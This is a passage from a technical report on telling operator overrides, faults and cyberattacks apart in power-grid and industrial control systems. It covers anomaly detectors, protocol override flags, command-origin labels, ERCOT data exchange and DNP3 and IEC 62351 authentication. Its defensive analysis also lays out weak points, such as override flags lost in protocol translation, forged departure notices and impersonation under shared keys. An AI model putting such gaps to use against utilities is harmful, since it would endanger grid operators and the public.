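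The same physical event can set off an alarm or pass without one, depending on whether the neighbours know about it beforehand. If they know that a disconnection is planned, they can adjust at the right moment; otherwise it looks like any other sudden change. The procedure assumes that the neighbours already have this information, and does not specify who tells them or why they should believe it. That is reasonable in work on faults, but an attacker could send a false notice of departure, which would lead the neighbours to stop checking a system that is still running.

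Plug-and-play monitoring also allows for only two states, connected and disconnected. These cover the case where a crew takes a whole area out of service. But an operator who opens one of three breakers, or holds a generator at half its usual output for an afternoon, has not disconnected the area, so the procedure specifies no change for the neighbours.

### Setting an alarm budget

Everything so far depends on where the threshold is set. Riverso and colleagues and Gallo and colleagues both set it at the sum of the largest model error and measurement noise that could occur. As long as those limits are right, false alarms are impossible, but a real deviation can go undetected if it is small enough to pass for error or noise. Riverso and colleagues can guarantee detection only once a fault's accumulated effect exceeds twice the threshold.

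Few real plants come with reliable worst-case limits. Boem, Riverso and colleagues, in *Stochastic Fault Detection in a Plug-and-Play Scenario*, therefore use only the average and the standard deviation of the errors, and place the threshold $\alpha$ standard deviations from the average. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the distribution of the errors, then limits the probability of a false alarm:

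$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha^2}.$$

Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires an $\alpha$ of about 31.6. If the errors were normally distributed, 3.3 would be enough. Not knowing the distribution makes the threshold nearly ten times as wide, so many of the deviations operators care about might go undetected.

The alternative is to choose an alarm budget, the rate of false alarms that operators agree to tolerate, and adjust the threshold on recorded data until the detector meets it. The number of false alarms a budget allows depends on how often the detector makes a decision. With a budget of 0.1%, a detector that scores each sample separately makes 1,440 decisions and raises 1.44 false alarms a day at one sample a minute. At one sample a second, it raises 86.4 a day, more than any control room would tolerate for long. The budget also applies to each test separately, so a controller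 that runs one test for each of three neighbours gets three times as many false alarms.

Three false alarms a day add up to about a thousand a year. If a neighbour suffers one attack in that year and the detector catches it, the alarm for the attack is one among about a thousand false ones. An hour-long attack would stand out because it would produce a run of alarms, but a long override might also produce one.

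### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a sodium plant

The most informative test at a fixed false-alarm budget is Blakely (2026), *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, which compared 11 detectors on data from the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant, and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The simulator has 53 channels (measurements and commands) and the sodium loop has 143. Both datasets have one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. Blakely calculates rates per sample, so a 0.1% budget allows about three false alarms a day and a 1% budget about 29. One of the neural detectors produces only about one score for every 20 samples, so a 0.1% budget would allow it roughly one false alarm a week.

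Neither recording contained an attack. Blakely wrote nine artificial disturbances, each representing a typical attack, and applied them to normal data, each scaled to the affected channel's operating range. The simulator lacked the equipment for two of the nine. Each disturbance came in four severities. The main results use the second, in which values often stray from normal operation but never leave the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not go off.

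The detectors belong to four families. Four detectors are classical statistical methods such as principal component analysis, which learns how channels normally move together and flags samples that don't fit. Two are neural networks that reconstruct or forecast the readings. Two learn which channels depend on each other, and three try to infer which channel drives which. All of them were trained only on undisturbed data from the plant in question.

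The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector in each family flagged at the 0.1% budget, first on the simulator and then on the real plant. It omits one causal detector whose scores were too coarse for so small a budget, and the replayed readings, for which every family scored zero on both the simulator and the plant.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
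|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Imitated operator actions | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Changes consistent with physics | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
| Decaying sensor precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
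| Drifting sensor | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |

On the plant, the neural detectors lost nearly all the detection performance they had achieved on the simulator. The best classical detector lost performance only on the oscillating flow, and it flagged every sample of the two disturbances that Blakely could run only on the plant. The figures are shares of samples flagged, not shares of attacks noticed, so a detector that scores 0.10 on an hour-long disturbance still raises about 12 alarms.

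The classical column slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it picks the best of four detectors for each disturbance after the results are in. An operator doesn't know in advance which disturbance is coming, and the choice of detector matters. One detector measures how fast channels change, so it does no better than chance when a reading shifts by a constant amount, and it scores a frozen sensor as less anomalous than a healthy one. Principal component analysis separated the frozen sensors from normal data perfectly. Running all four would cover these gaps, but could produce up to four times as many false alarms.

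Blakely can't say why detection fell. The two data sets come from different processes, so the simulation may not be the cause. Blakely also set the thresholds on data used to train the detectors, and the false-alarm rate on new data could well be higher. None of the disturbances adapted to the detector, as a capable attacker might. Because Blakely wrote the changes into recordings, nothing in the plant responded to them. When a disturbance altered a valve command, for example, the flow behind the valve did not change.

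That last limitation affects the disturbance most relevant here, a series of small, infrequent set-point changes that each look like an operator's. The best classical detector flagged all of them on the real plant. It would be worrying if it also flagged real operators' changes, but this result doesn't show whether it would. Unlike real set-point changes, the artificial ones did not move the process, and the detector may have flagged them because that response was missing.

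The sodium plant was also almost always in steady operation. Of the 2,796 segments in its record, 96.4% were steady and 3.4% were in transition, a label that covers every segment with an operator's set-point change. The record contains no start-ups or shutdowns. An average false-alarm rate of 0.1% can include a much higher rate during transitions. Suppose that transitions also took up 3.4% of the time (only a guess, since the segments differ in length) and that all the false alarms fell within them. The detector would then flag nearly 3% of transition samples and still average 0.1% overall, and an hour under manual control would produce three or four false alarms.

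Blakely expects that neural detectors might perform better on a plant that is often in transition, because a fixed statistical description of normal operation does not fit such a plant. This is plausible, but nobody can check it with these data.

### Simpler detectors, and moving them between plants

Evidence for simple detectors also comes from outside the sodium plant. Wolsing and colleagues compared GeCo with five leading intrusion detectors and found that it did better on most measures. Across four data sets, it also performed about as well as rules that experts had written by hand. Such rules are hard to write. A group of experts from Singapore's water utility spent months trying to model the testbed with the tank and failed.

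An operator can also read an equation like GeCo's. Each alarm is tied to a particular sensor and comes with a prediction that somebody who knows the plant can check. A neural network that scores 143 channels at once may raise an alarm just as quickly, but a person then has to find out what it was about, and that time accumulates when there are several false alarms a day.

Two plants are rarely identical, so GeCo reuses its method but fits new equations to each plant's own records. A detector's published score transfers much less well to another plant. Blakely reports that Hartung and colleagues tested thirty methods on the Tennessee Eastman simulator and two pilot plants. The methods scored far lower on the real data than researchers usually report for the simulator, and none was consistently the best.

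The order of the detectors may carry over somewhat better than their scores. At the 0.1% budget, the rankings on Blakely's two processes disagreed for about 22% of detector pairs. But with only ten detectors, this level of agreement could be luck, and it weakens when Blakely pools the data in other ways. A company choosing a detector for its boundary with a neighbour could use a simulator to draw up a shortlist, but it would still have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates on its own data.

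### Scheduled shutdowns that looked like anomalies

A study from the French electricity company EDF shows how anomaly detectors respond when people change a plant on purpose. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran 29 detection methods on 25 years of hourly data from the four reactors of a nuclear site on the Gironde estuary. They wanted to detect early when dead leaves carried in by rivers were clogging the cooling-water filters, which can cause a reactor to shut down automatically. The record contained 20 such shutdowns, in six clusters.

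Most methods found the two obvious clusters, but few found the isolated ones. Many methods also raised the same false alarms. Two of these, on 20 July 2012 and 4 July 2013, coincided with scheduled shutdowns of reactor 1, which the methods flagged because the readings no longer looked normal.

Another alarm shared by many detectors, on 20 March 2007, was counted as false but may have been correct. High river flow and then a strong spring tide had created ideal conditions for clogging, but no automatic shutdown followed. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have stepped in beforehand. If so, the detectors were right about the danger but were marked wrong because staff had dealt with it.

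Combining the detectors helped here, and the plain average of all 29 ranked among the top six. But agreement among them was not strong evidence, because they all worked from the same 13 series of pressures, threshold counts, wind, water levels and river flows, none of which recorded which shutdowns were planned. On the two July dates, adding more detectors would only have produced more agreement on the same mistake. Parrino and colleagues found the explanation outside the data set, in sources that included the French nuclear safety authority. EDF has not put any of the methods into operation.

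These detectors compared new readings with old ones. A test based on physical laws, such as the tank equation, might not have raised an alarm during a planned shutdown if its model included the reactor's changed operation. But when such a test does raise an alarm, the residual has only a size, a direction and a location, and a repair crew's switching can produce the same residual as an intruder's.

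When a residual crosses the threshold, the monitor of Boem and colleagues reports a fault, while the algorithm of Gallo and colleagues reports an attack. These labels slightly obscure the fact that both methods make the same comparison. They differ because Boem and colleagues allowed only equipment to go wrong in their model, while Gallo and colleagues allowed only messages to. The method of Boem and colleagues can then test the residual against a list of known faults, but telling overrides from faults and attacks also requires other kinds of evidence.

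Suppose a voltmeter in the microgrid fails, and an operator types in a sensible value by hand so that the neighbouring controllers still receive a reading. If that value is far enough from the true voltage, the neighbours' monitors will report an attack on the link. They will have calculated the residual correctly, but it cannot be used to determine that a person entered the value.

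## Reading the override signals in existing industrial protocols

Many protocols that carry industrial measurements reserve a bit to mark a value that an operator entered by hand, such as a voltage typed in because the meter has failed. With this bit, neighbouring controllers don't have to infer the substitution from a residual. Some protocols also label each command with where it came from and whether a person or a program issued it.

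The marker on values misses some human overrides. If a repair crew actually opens a breaker, the reported position "open" is a true reading, so it carries no forced flag. Only a label on the command could show that a person ordered the switching, and that label goes to the equipment that operates the breaker, not to the neighbour.

### Markers on an overridden value

Many electricity and water utilities collect readings from remote sites with DNP3 (Distributed Network Protocol). A computer at the site, called the outstation, sends each reading to the control room, usually with a byte of eight flags. For a two-state reading such as a switch position, Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 mapping configuration page* lists bit 0 as ONLINE, bit 3 as REMOTE_FORCED, bit 4 as LOCAL_FORCED and bit 7 as the state. A healthy point that is on has the byte 128 + 1 = 129. If somebody at the outstation forces the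 same point to "on", the byte becomes 128 + 16 + 1 = 145. The state bit is the same in both bytes, so software that reads only that bit cannot detect the override.

LOCAL_FORCED means that the value was overridden at the outstation, possibly by a person with a local access device or by a program running there, according to Schneider Electric's *DNP3 Driver-Specific &lt;Update Type&gt; Status Values*. REMOTE_FORCED means that the override happened at another device further downstream, which passes its readings to the outstation. ABB, the Swiss equipment maker, describes the same flag as a value "forced or overridden remotely", which an engineer could easily take to mean an override from the control room. Anyone who needs to know where the person was should first find out which meaning the neighbour's equipment uses.

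IEC 60870-5, a family of protocols common in Europe, has a "substituted" bit for a replaced value and a "blocked" bit for a frozen one. OPC, a set of standards for passing data between programs from different makers, gives each value a quality code, and one of the "good" codes means "local override". MathWorks' *Quality Substatus* explains that this typically means somebody has disconnected the device and entered a value by hand. A program that checks only for good quality will accept the overridden value like any other reading.

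The table includes one more flag, from the substation standard IEC 61850, because it separates people from programs.

| Signal | What a receiver may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DNP3 LOCAL_FORCED | The outstation replaced the reading | Person or program |
| DNP3 REMOTE_FORCED | A device beyond the outstation probably replaced the reading | Person or program; vendors disagree on the location |
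| DNP3 LOCAL_CONTROL | At least one output is in local operation, so remote commands may fail | Which output, and whether anyone has changed it |
| IEC 60870-5 "substituted" | A dispatcher or an automatic function set the value | Which of the two |
| IEC 60870-5 "blocked" | The value is frozen at its state before the block | Who or what blocked it; the true value now |
| OPC "local override" | Somebody probably entered the value by hand | Who, and why |
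| IEC 61850 operatorBlocked | An operator froze the value | Which operator, and why |

LOCAL_CONTROL is a single bit for the whole outstation and concerns its outputs, the points through which a control room operates equipment. Schneider Electric's *DNP3 IIN Flags* explains that the company's control-room software logs an event whenever the bit is on. That event can be an early sign that someone has taken control at the site, possibly before they have changed anything.

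The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard (IEC, 2020) has unusually precise rules for the operatorBlocked flag. An operator or an automatic function can freeze a value, and both mark it as old data. Only an operator's freeze also sets operatorBlocked, which an operator must then clear. In the standard's example, an operator freezes an input to keep its last value before switching off the auxiliary supply. The flag doesn't cover values that someone types in. A separate field records those substitutions, but not who made them.

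An override flag doesn't rule out a fault, since operators often force a value because a meter has broken. The flag also doesn't show that whoever forced the value was entitled to do so.

### How the markers get lost

A flag may be off only because the sending equipment never sets it. In the IEC 60870-5 software described in Beckhoff's *Quality Flags*, the controller's program sets and clears most of the quality bits, and the software forwards them unchanged. If the programmer didn't write code to set the "substituted" bit, a value typed in by an operator goes out as an ordinary measurement. Similarly, in IEC 61850, equipment that doesn't support operatorBlocked uses the default value, "false", so the receiver can't tell whether nobody has frozen the value or the device is unable to report it.

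The receiving software may also discard the flag. Schneider Electric's *Configure Override Properties* describes a tick box that sets whether the software uses or ignores LOCAL_FORCED for a given measurement. WinCC OA, a control-room package from Siemens, carries over the "invalid" bit of IEC 60870-5 automatically, but an engineer has to configure a place for "substituted", according to WinCC OA's *Quality identification*.

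Software can lose more information when it translates between protocols. *Quality Information*, published by Elipse, a Brazilian maker of control-room software, shows that the company's DNP3 driver converts both LOCAL_FORCED and REMOTE_FORCED to OPC code 216, "good, local override", so the code doesn't show where the value was forced. Elipse's *Quality* covers its driver for IEC 60870-5-104 (the version of IEC 60870-5 that runs over ordinary computer networks), which assigns code 196 to a good but substituted value and uses 216 for a value that arrived without a valid timestamp.

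If a gateway reads a forced value through the DNP3 driver and passes it on with its code, 216, through the 104 driver, the second driver interprets 216 as describing the timestamp. It sends the value with no quality bits set, so the next control room receives what looks like a normal measurement. An engineer could convert 216 to 196 between the two drivers, but would first have to know about the problem.

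The 104 driver also keeps the "substituted" mark only if the quality is otherwise good. If the value is also out of date, the result is "bad, not connected". Operators may well substitute values when a connection has failed, so the mark can disappear when it would be most useful. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, IEC 62361-2 maps the quality codes of these protocols onto each other and documents what the mapping may lose.

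A missing flag is therefore weak evidence unless the receiver knows how reliably flags arrive. Let $c$ be the share of overridden values that reach the receiver with their flag intact. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of strange readings from a neighbour are overrides, and that the other 40% have causes that never turn on the flag. Then

$$P(\text{override} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{0.6\,(1-c)}{0.6\,(1-c) + 0.4}.$$

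If 95% of the flags arrive, a missing flag reduces the probability of an override from 60% to about 7%. If only half arrive, the probability falls only to 43%. A company can estimate the share that arrives, $c$, by having its neighbour force a few harmless values and counting how many flags come through.

### Labels on a command

IEC 61850 goes much further than the other protocols in identifying the source of a command. Each command to a switch contains an originator category, a number from 0 to 8. Corna and Oliveira (2025), in *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems*, explain how substation equipment uses it. Six of the numbers combine a level of control with a distinction between operators and automatic functions:

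| Level | Operator | Automatic function |
|---|---|---|
| Bay (the equipment of one circuit) | 1 | 4 |
| Station (the whole substation) | 2 | 5 |
| Remote (a control centre) | 3 | 6 |

Category 7 is for a technician's maintenance tool, and category 8 is for a command of unidentified origin. Category 0 means the equipment doesn't support the scheme.

An AI controller that sends its own commands belongs in the automatic category. If it only recommends an action and an operator clicks to carry it out, the command is categorised as the operator's. The category can't show whether the operator thought about the recommendation before clicking.

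A second field, the originator identity, names the sender. By default, WinCC OA fills it with the name of the computer, the project and the driver number, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*. That may be enough to identify the control room, but not the operator.

### Local and remote control authority

The device that operates a breaker can refuse a command because of its category. This is control authority, a setting that determines which level may operate the breaker at a given moment. Three data fields do most of the work:

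- **Loc** gives control to the people and equipment close by. There is one for the bay and another for the breaker itself. With the bay's Loc on, the device accepts commands only from the bay level. The breaker's Loc blocks network commands from every level.
- **LocKey** reflects a physical key or toggle switch. Turning it switches on the corresponding Loc.
- **LocSta** gives control to the station level. The device's own logic can switch it on, and so can a command over the network.

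If all of these are off, the device accepts only remote commands. Another setting, MltLev, lets it accept commands from several levels at once. With MltLev on and the others off, it accepts commands from all three levels.

None of these settings can stop a person from operating the breaker by hand in the yard, because control authority works by filtering network messages and manual operation doesn't send any. This is good for safety, since faulty or hostile remote software can't use the settings to take away that last means of control. But it also means that the most direct kind of override has no originator category. Other systems can at best learn that the breaker has moved and that a Loc setting is on.

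### Two test scenarios

Corna and Oliveira set up a device with six senders, one for each of categories 1 to 6. They also sent commands with category 8 and with category 9, which doesn't exist. After each command, they read the device's service tracking report, which contains an error code and a more specific reason code.

In the first scenario, they gave control to the bay level. In the second, somebody turned a key in the substation yard, which switched on the breaker's own Loc.

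| Category | Bay level in control | Key turned in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 (bay) | Accepted: error 0, reason 25 (successfully executed) | Refused: error 8, reason 2 (blocked by switching hierarchy) |
| 2, 5 (station) and 3, 6 (remote) | Refused: error 8, reason 2 | Refused: error 8, reason 2 |
| 8 (unidentified) | Refused: error 3, reason 20 (no access authority) | Same refusal |
| 9 (nonexistent) | Refused: error 3, reason 1 (not supported) | Same refusal |

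If a controller's command fails with reason code 2, another level has control, so the controller needn't conclude that the breaker is broken or that an attacker is interfering. But the code doesn't show that a person took control, because the device's own logic can also switch on the bay's Loc.

Under these settings, the device accepts or refuses commands according to the level they come from, regardless of whether a person or a program sent them. In the first scenario, it accepted commands from an automatic controller in the bay and refused those from a human operator at the control centre. To overrule that controller, the operator would have to get the authority changed first or send someone to the substation. The originator category contains the information needed to favour people, but these settings don't use it that way.

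The results for maintenance tools are incomplete. Corna and Oliveira conclude that the device accepted commands from the maintenance tool in the first scenario, but their results include no command with category 7. This gap matters because a technician with a laptop is an ordinary source of unexpected switching. The tests also didn't include a sender configured with the wrong category, so they show that the device sorts categories correctly, but not whether the categories it receives are accurate.

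### Whether other protocols identify the sender

Corna and Oliveira also claim that DNP3, Modbus (an older and very simple industrial protocol) and IEC 60870-5-104 provide no way to trace where a command came from. Both authors work for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which makes protective relays and has a commercial interest in the comparison. The claim is right about Modbus but too strong for the other two protocols.

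The header of an IEC 104 message includes an originator address (Matoušek, 2017, *Description and analysis of IEC 104 Protocol*). Schneider Electric's *Specify the Originator Address* explains that this number, from 0 to 255, identifies the controlling station that sent the message. It is used mainly to send the reply only to the station that asked. Schneider's software sets the address to 0 by default, which sends the reply to every controlling station, so the field identifies the sender only if somebody has changed the default.

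A 104 message that reports a change can also give its cause. In the list published by Elipse, code 11 means a remote command caused the change, and code 12 means a local command did. For the open breaker, the cause code may be more useful than the originator address because it is sent with the report of the new position. Neither code identifies the person or program that gave the command.

DNP3 puts a source address in the header of every frame, so the outstation can see which master station supposedly sent a command. A Modbus request contains the address of the device that should act on it, but not the sender's address. If the request travels over an ordinary computer network, the receiver can still see the sender's network address, but that address isn't part of Modbus.

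The claim would be correct if it were narrowed to this: none of the three protocols has a standard field, like the one in IEC 61850, that distinguishes an operator's command from a program's.

### Who fills in the originator category

The sender's configuration determines the category. In WinCC OA, one configuration entry selects the level, and a bit in each command marks whether the command is automatic. When the entry is 3, a command is sent as "remote control" if the bit is off and as "automatic-remote" if it is on. If an engineer forgets to set the bit in an automatic routine, every command from that routine looks like an operator's. The originator identity is also configurable.

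The sending system sets the originator category, so a receiver can trust that label no more than it trusts the system and its administrators. In the Ukrainian blackout, the attackers operated the breakers through the companies' own control software. If those systems had used originator categories, each command would have carried the category the software normally sent. Cryptographic protection can show that nobody altered a label in transit, but not that the label was true when it was sent.

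The categories are still worth recording. Most wrong labels probably come from careless configuration, and a company can check its own labels by sending a test command from each source. A correct label also rules out many explanations. For example, if a command is correctly marked "automatic-bay", investigators can focus on one program in one substation.

### What the control centre next door receives

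Neighbouring grid companies usually exchange selected data between their control centres over ICCP, the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol, rather than reading each other's substation messages. How much override information they share depends on the rules for each exchange, and the rules in Texas are public.

ERCOT runs the grid that covers most of Texas and collects data from the companies that own lines or represent power plants. In its ICCP handbook, ERCOT (2025) requires each value to come with two main quality attributes, Validity and Current Source. Validity is VALID, HELD, SUSPECT or NOT_VALID. Current Source is TELEMETERED (from a field device), CALCULATED, ESTIMATED or MANUAL. ERCOT also records where each value normally comes from. If a value that normally comes from a meter arrives as MANUAL, ERCOT's system marks it "manually replaced".

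This works well if the company's system reports the source correctly, but the handbook mentions systems that always send TELEMETERED, even for values that an operator always enters. ERCOT corrects the label when its own record lists the value as normally manual. If the value normally comes from a meter, the record gives ERCOT no reason to correct the label, so an operator's replacement would pass as a measurement.

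ERCOT sends out much less information than it receives. When it sends out a value that normally comes from a meter, the handbook's entry for Current Source is TELEMETERED, "always set". Values that are normally calculated, estimated or manual are also marked with their usual source, so the attribute no longer shows whether somebody has replaced the value.

Suppose an operator at company A replaces a failed reading of the power on a line, and ERCOT passes this reading on to company B:

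1. Company A sends the value as MANUAL and HELD, since ERCOT expects the operator to take the meter out of the regular readings at the same time.
2. ERCOT's own operators see "manually replaced".
3. Company B receives TELEMETERED and, under the handbook's definitions, SUSPECT.

If the connection to the meter had failed and nobody had intervened, company B would also have received TELEMETERED and SUSPECT. Company B therefore cannot tell an override from a fault using these codes, although ERCOT could. The ambiguity comes from the rules rather than one company's mistake, because the operating guide from ERCOT (2026) requires quality codes in both directions to follow the handbook.

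Company B can't set up an ICCP link with company A on this network to get the missing information directly, because ERCOT's routers accept only traffic addressed to ERCOT. The two companies may have other connections, which the handbook doesn't cover.

The originator category has no standard place in this exchange. ICCP divides its functions into numbered blocks, and ERCOT uses only the two for real-time data. When a crew at company A opens a breaker, company B can learn at most that the breaker is open, that the reading is valid, and that it comes from a field device. Company B would receive the same message if an intruder had opened the breaker.

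The handbook does define codes for reporting any device as "auto" or "manual" and as "local" or "remote", so a company could send a breaker's control mode as a separate data point within the rules. *Understanding SCADA Measurements*, from Oracle, also lists "entered" and "tag on" among the quality codes that a SCADA system may supply to Oracle's utility software. Operators tag equipment for reasons such as a crew working on it, so a tag that reached the neighbour could explain an open breaker better than any forced flag.

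Other regions may pass on more or less than Texas does. A company that wants to know what its controller can learn about a neighbour's overrides has to trace one value from the neighbour's substation to its own screen and check which marks are still attached when it arrives.

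## Authenticating an override and the authority behind it

An override signal that reaches the neighbouring company with all its marks intact may still be a forgery. Many industrial protocols have no check on the sender, so anyone who gets onto the network can send a command with whatever flags and labels they like. A receiver therefore needs authentication (checking who sent a message) and authorisation (checking whether that sender may do what the message asks). In practice it can check that:

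1. the message is the same as when it left the sender;
2. the message is fresh, and not a recording of an earlier one;
3. the sender holds a particular secret key;
4. the holder of that key has a role that permits this command.

A hostile command can pass all four checks, because the message doesn't contain the sender's intentions and a stolen key still works.

The equipment that makes these checks usually belongs to the company whose operator gives the command. The neighbouring company only gets a report afterwards, so it can authenticate at most the report. In Texas, where ERCOT relays the data, authenticating it would show only that the report came from ERCOT.

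### A challenge before each command

DNP3, the protocol with the LOCAL_FORCED flag, has an optional extension for checking the sender. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) sets out how it works between a master (the control room's computer) and an outstation in the field:

1. The master sends a command, such as "open breaker 14".
2. The outstation holds the command and sends back a challenge, which contains random data.
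3. The master uses a secret key to compute a short code from the command and the challenge, and sends the code.
4. The outstation does the same calculation. If the codes match, it opens the breaker. If they differ, it must not.

The code is a message authentication code (MAC):

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(u, c, m).$$

Here $K$ is the session key that both ends hold, $u$ is a number identifying the user at the master, $c$ is the random challenge data and $m$ is the command. Changing any of them changes $t$, and nobody can feasibly compute $t$ without $K$. If an intruder on the line changes "breaker 14" to "breaker 15" in the command, the codes no longer match. If the intruder records the exchange and replays it the next day, the old code fails because the outstation has issued a new challenge.

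A matching code shows that the command is unaltered and belongs to a fresh exchange, and that the sender has the key. But the operator may have made the decision hours earlier, or a program on the master may have sent the command with no operator involved.

Outstations must challenge every command that operates equipment or changes a setting. To save time, a master may compute the code from the most recent challenge and send it with the command, which removes two messages from the exchange.

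The master replaces the session keys at intervals of minutes to weeks, encrypting the new ones with an "update key" that may stay the same for years. If either end detects a communication failure, it must assume that the session keys are compromised and refuse to use them. So after a storm breaks the link, the master has to set new keys before an operator's next command can get through.

The design itself seems sound. Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner (2018) analysed version 5 with formal methods in *Secure Authentication in the Grid* and found that its core has the intended security properties. Those properties concern the messages between the two machines, so the result doesn't cover an intruder who is already operating the master.

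### The person behind the master station

Version 5 also gave each user a number, an update key and possibly a role, which were supposed to let the outstation tell operators apart and keep an audit trail.

This didn't work. *Authentication of individual users in DNP3 Secure Authentication* (2019), a post by the chair of the task force revising the protocol's security, explains that the master needed each user's update key to open a session for that user, so it could impersonate any of them without their knowledge. This meant the outstation only ever authenticated the master. In February 2019 the DNP Technical Committee declared the feature, which most makers of field devices had never implemented, obsolete. The decision also removed it from IEC 62351-5, which covers secure authentication for the IEC 60870-5 protocols.

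An engineer can still set up several associations between one master and one outstation, each with different rights. But the master then has the combined rights of all of them, and so does anyone who controls it.

Shared keys also make it hard to prove to a neighbouring company who issued a command. Suppose company A wants to show company B that A's control room ordered a breaker to open, and hands over the logged command with its authentication code. Company B can't check the code without the key. If A hands over the key too, the code still proves little, because the outstation had the same key and could have produced it. A digital signature avoids this problem because the sender signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. DNP3 Secure Authentication doesn't sign commands this way.

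Outstations must count events such as authentication failures, and they may report the counts to masters that took no part in the exchange. A sudden rise could warn another control room that someone is guessing at keys, though an intruder with a valid key wouldn't cause any failures.

### Three milliseconds for a protection message

The IEC 62351 series adds security to the main power-system protocols. According to IEC, these include the IEC 60870-6 family, which includes ICCP. Part 6 covers the fast messages inside an IEC 61850 substation. Some signal breakers to open during a short circuit, and others carry a continuous stream of current and voltage samples.

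IEC 61850 allows some protection messages only 3 milliseconds from end to end. The 2007 version of part 6 recommended RSA, a common type of digital signature. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) reports that checking one such signature took several milliseconds, while a new sample arrives every 0.25 milliseconds.

The 2020 version therefore recommends MACs with shared keys. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) describes how the sending device adds three fields to a message: the MAC, a key identifier, and a value that makes each MAC unique even if the content repeats. The receiving device recomputes the MAC and discards the message if the result differs from the MAC it received.

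However, all the devices in a group hold the same key. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (2025) points out that any of them can therefore impersonate another. In a group of 20, a valid MAC shows only that the message came from one of the 20 devices, or from someone who has taken the key from one of them.

The time limit is a good reason not to sign protection messages, but it hardly applies to overrides. An operator takes seconds to select a breaker and confirm the command, so the few milliseconds a signature adds would make no practical difference. If a company's override commands are unsigned, the cause is probably cost, old equipment or the difficulty of managing keys.

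### Roles for people and programs

Part 8 of the series covers authorisation. Its second edition, which IEC (2026) published in July, assigns people, automated systems and software applications to roles, and allows each role only the access it needs. An AI controller can have a role just as an operator can.

The subject presents an access token, a digital document that states the subject's role. IEC's *Power systems management and associated information exchange* (2025), the draft of the new edition, lists what the receiving equipment should verify, including who issued the token, whether it is still valid, whether anyone has revoked it, and which area of responsibility it covers. For example, if an operator's token covers only the northern substations, a breaker in the south should reject the operator's command even though the operator is genuine.

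The standard leaves each company to assign roles and manage keys, so a technically valid token can still carry a role that its holder should not have. An operator who moved to another department last month may keep the right to switch lines until somebody updates the records. The opposite error is more dangerous in an emergency, when the only engineer on site may be a stand-in who has not been given the role.

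A role also doesn't show whether the subject is a person or a program, since both can hold one. The receiver still needs something like the originator category to tell them apart.

The new edition sorts security events, such as a failed check, into four levels of severity: notice, warning, error and alarm. A warning is a departure from normal operation that isn't necessarily an attack. Even an alarm, which calls for immediate action, only "might indicate unauthorized activity". These levels are a better starting point for a neighbouring controller than the datasets that label every moment either "normal" or "attack".

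### How many networks use these checks

Probably only a minority of operational technology (OT) networks can authenticate an override. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, states that "most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption". The agencies add that some newer protocols, including DNP3, have secure versions, but that companies often leave these disabled to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older equipment.

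They give no percentage, and neither does CISA's separate study of barriers to secure communication, published in February 2026. MeriTalk quotes the study as saying that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for over two decades but have not been widely adopted. A lack of products isn't the main obstacle. *Progress in DNP3 security* (2015) reports that several vendors showed their versions of DNP3 Secure Authentication working together at an event held by the Electric Power Research Institute in autumn 2014.

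CISA interviewed owners and operators in five sectors, including energy and water, to find out why they held back from secure communication. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, they reported that upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the original component. Most found it hard to manage the certificates that public keys require. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to its owner until an expiry date. Operators look after the field devices and security staff look after the certificates, so sometimes nobody is fully responsible for renewing them. Many operators also believed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace, but a device can sign a message and leave it readable.

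DNP3 is the most widely used protocol for electricity transmission and distribution in North America, according to the DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications*. But the edition of the standard that contains version 5 of Secure Authentication (IEEE, 2012) has been inactive since March 2023, because IEEE retires standards that go ten years without a revision. The next edition is still a draft. The Users Group lists version 6 of Secure Authentication among its recent and current developments, along with a protocol for managing what each master may do.

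A company that can't replace its equipment can put a gateway in front of it. The gateway authenticates traffic from outside and passes it to the old devices as unprotected messages. This is much cheaper than replacing the devices, but an intruder who is already behind the gateway can still send them commands.

For a neighbouring controller, an unauthenticated message is therefore weak evidence of an attack. If most legitimate messages arrive unsigned, a missing signature mainly shows that the neighbour has old equipment.

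### Identity and delegation for AI agents

Industrial protocols can at best identify a machine and its role. When an AI system gives the command, it would also be useful to check which person, if anyone, authorised the system to act.

A signed delegation could provide this. A person, or a system acting for that person, signs a statement of what the agent may do and for how long, and the agent presents it with each request. The receiver can then check the agent's identity and the limits of its authority. OAuth, the standard many websites use to give one service limited access to a person's account on another, already uses similar tokens. The power industry has started to adopt OAuth too, and the 2025 draft of IEC 62351-8 allows it to issue access tokens for power equipment.

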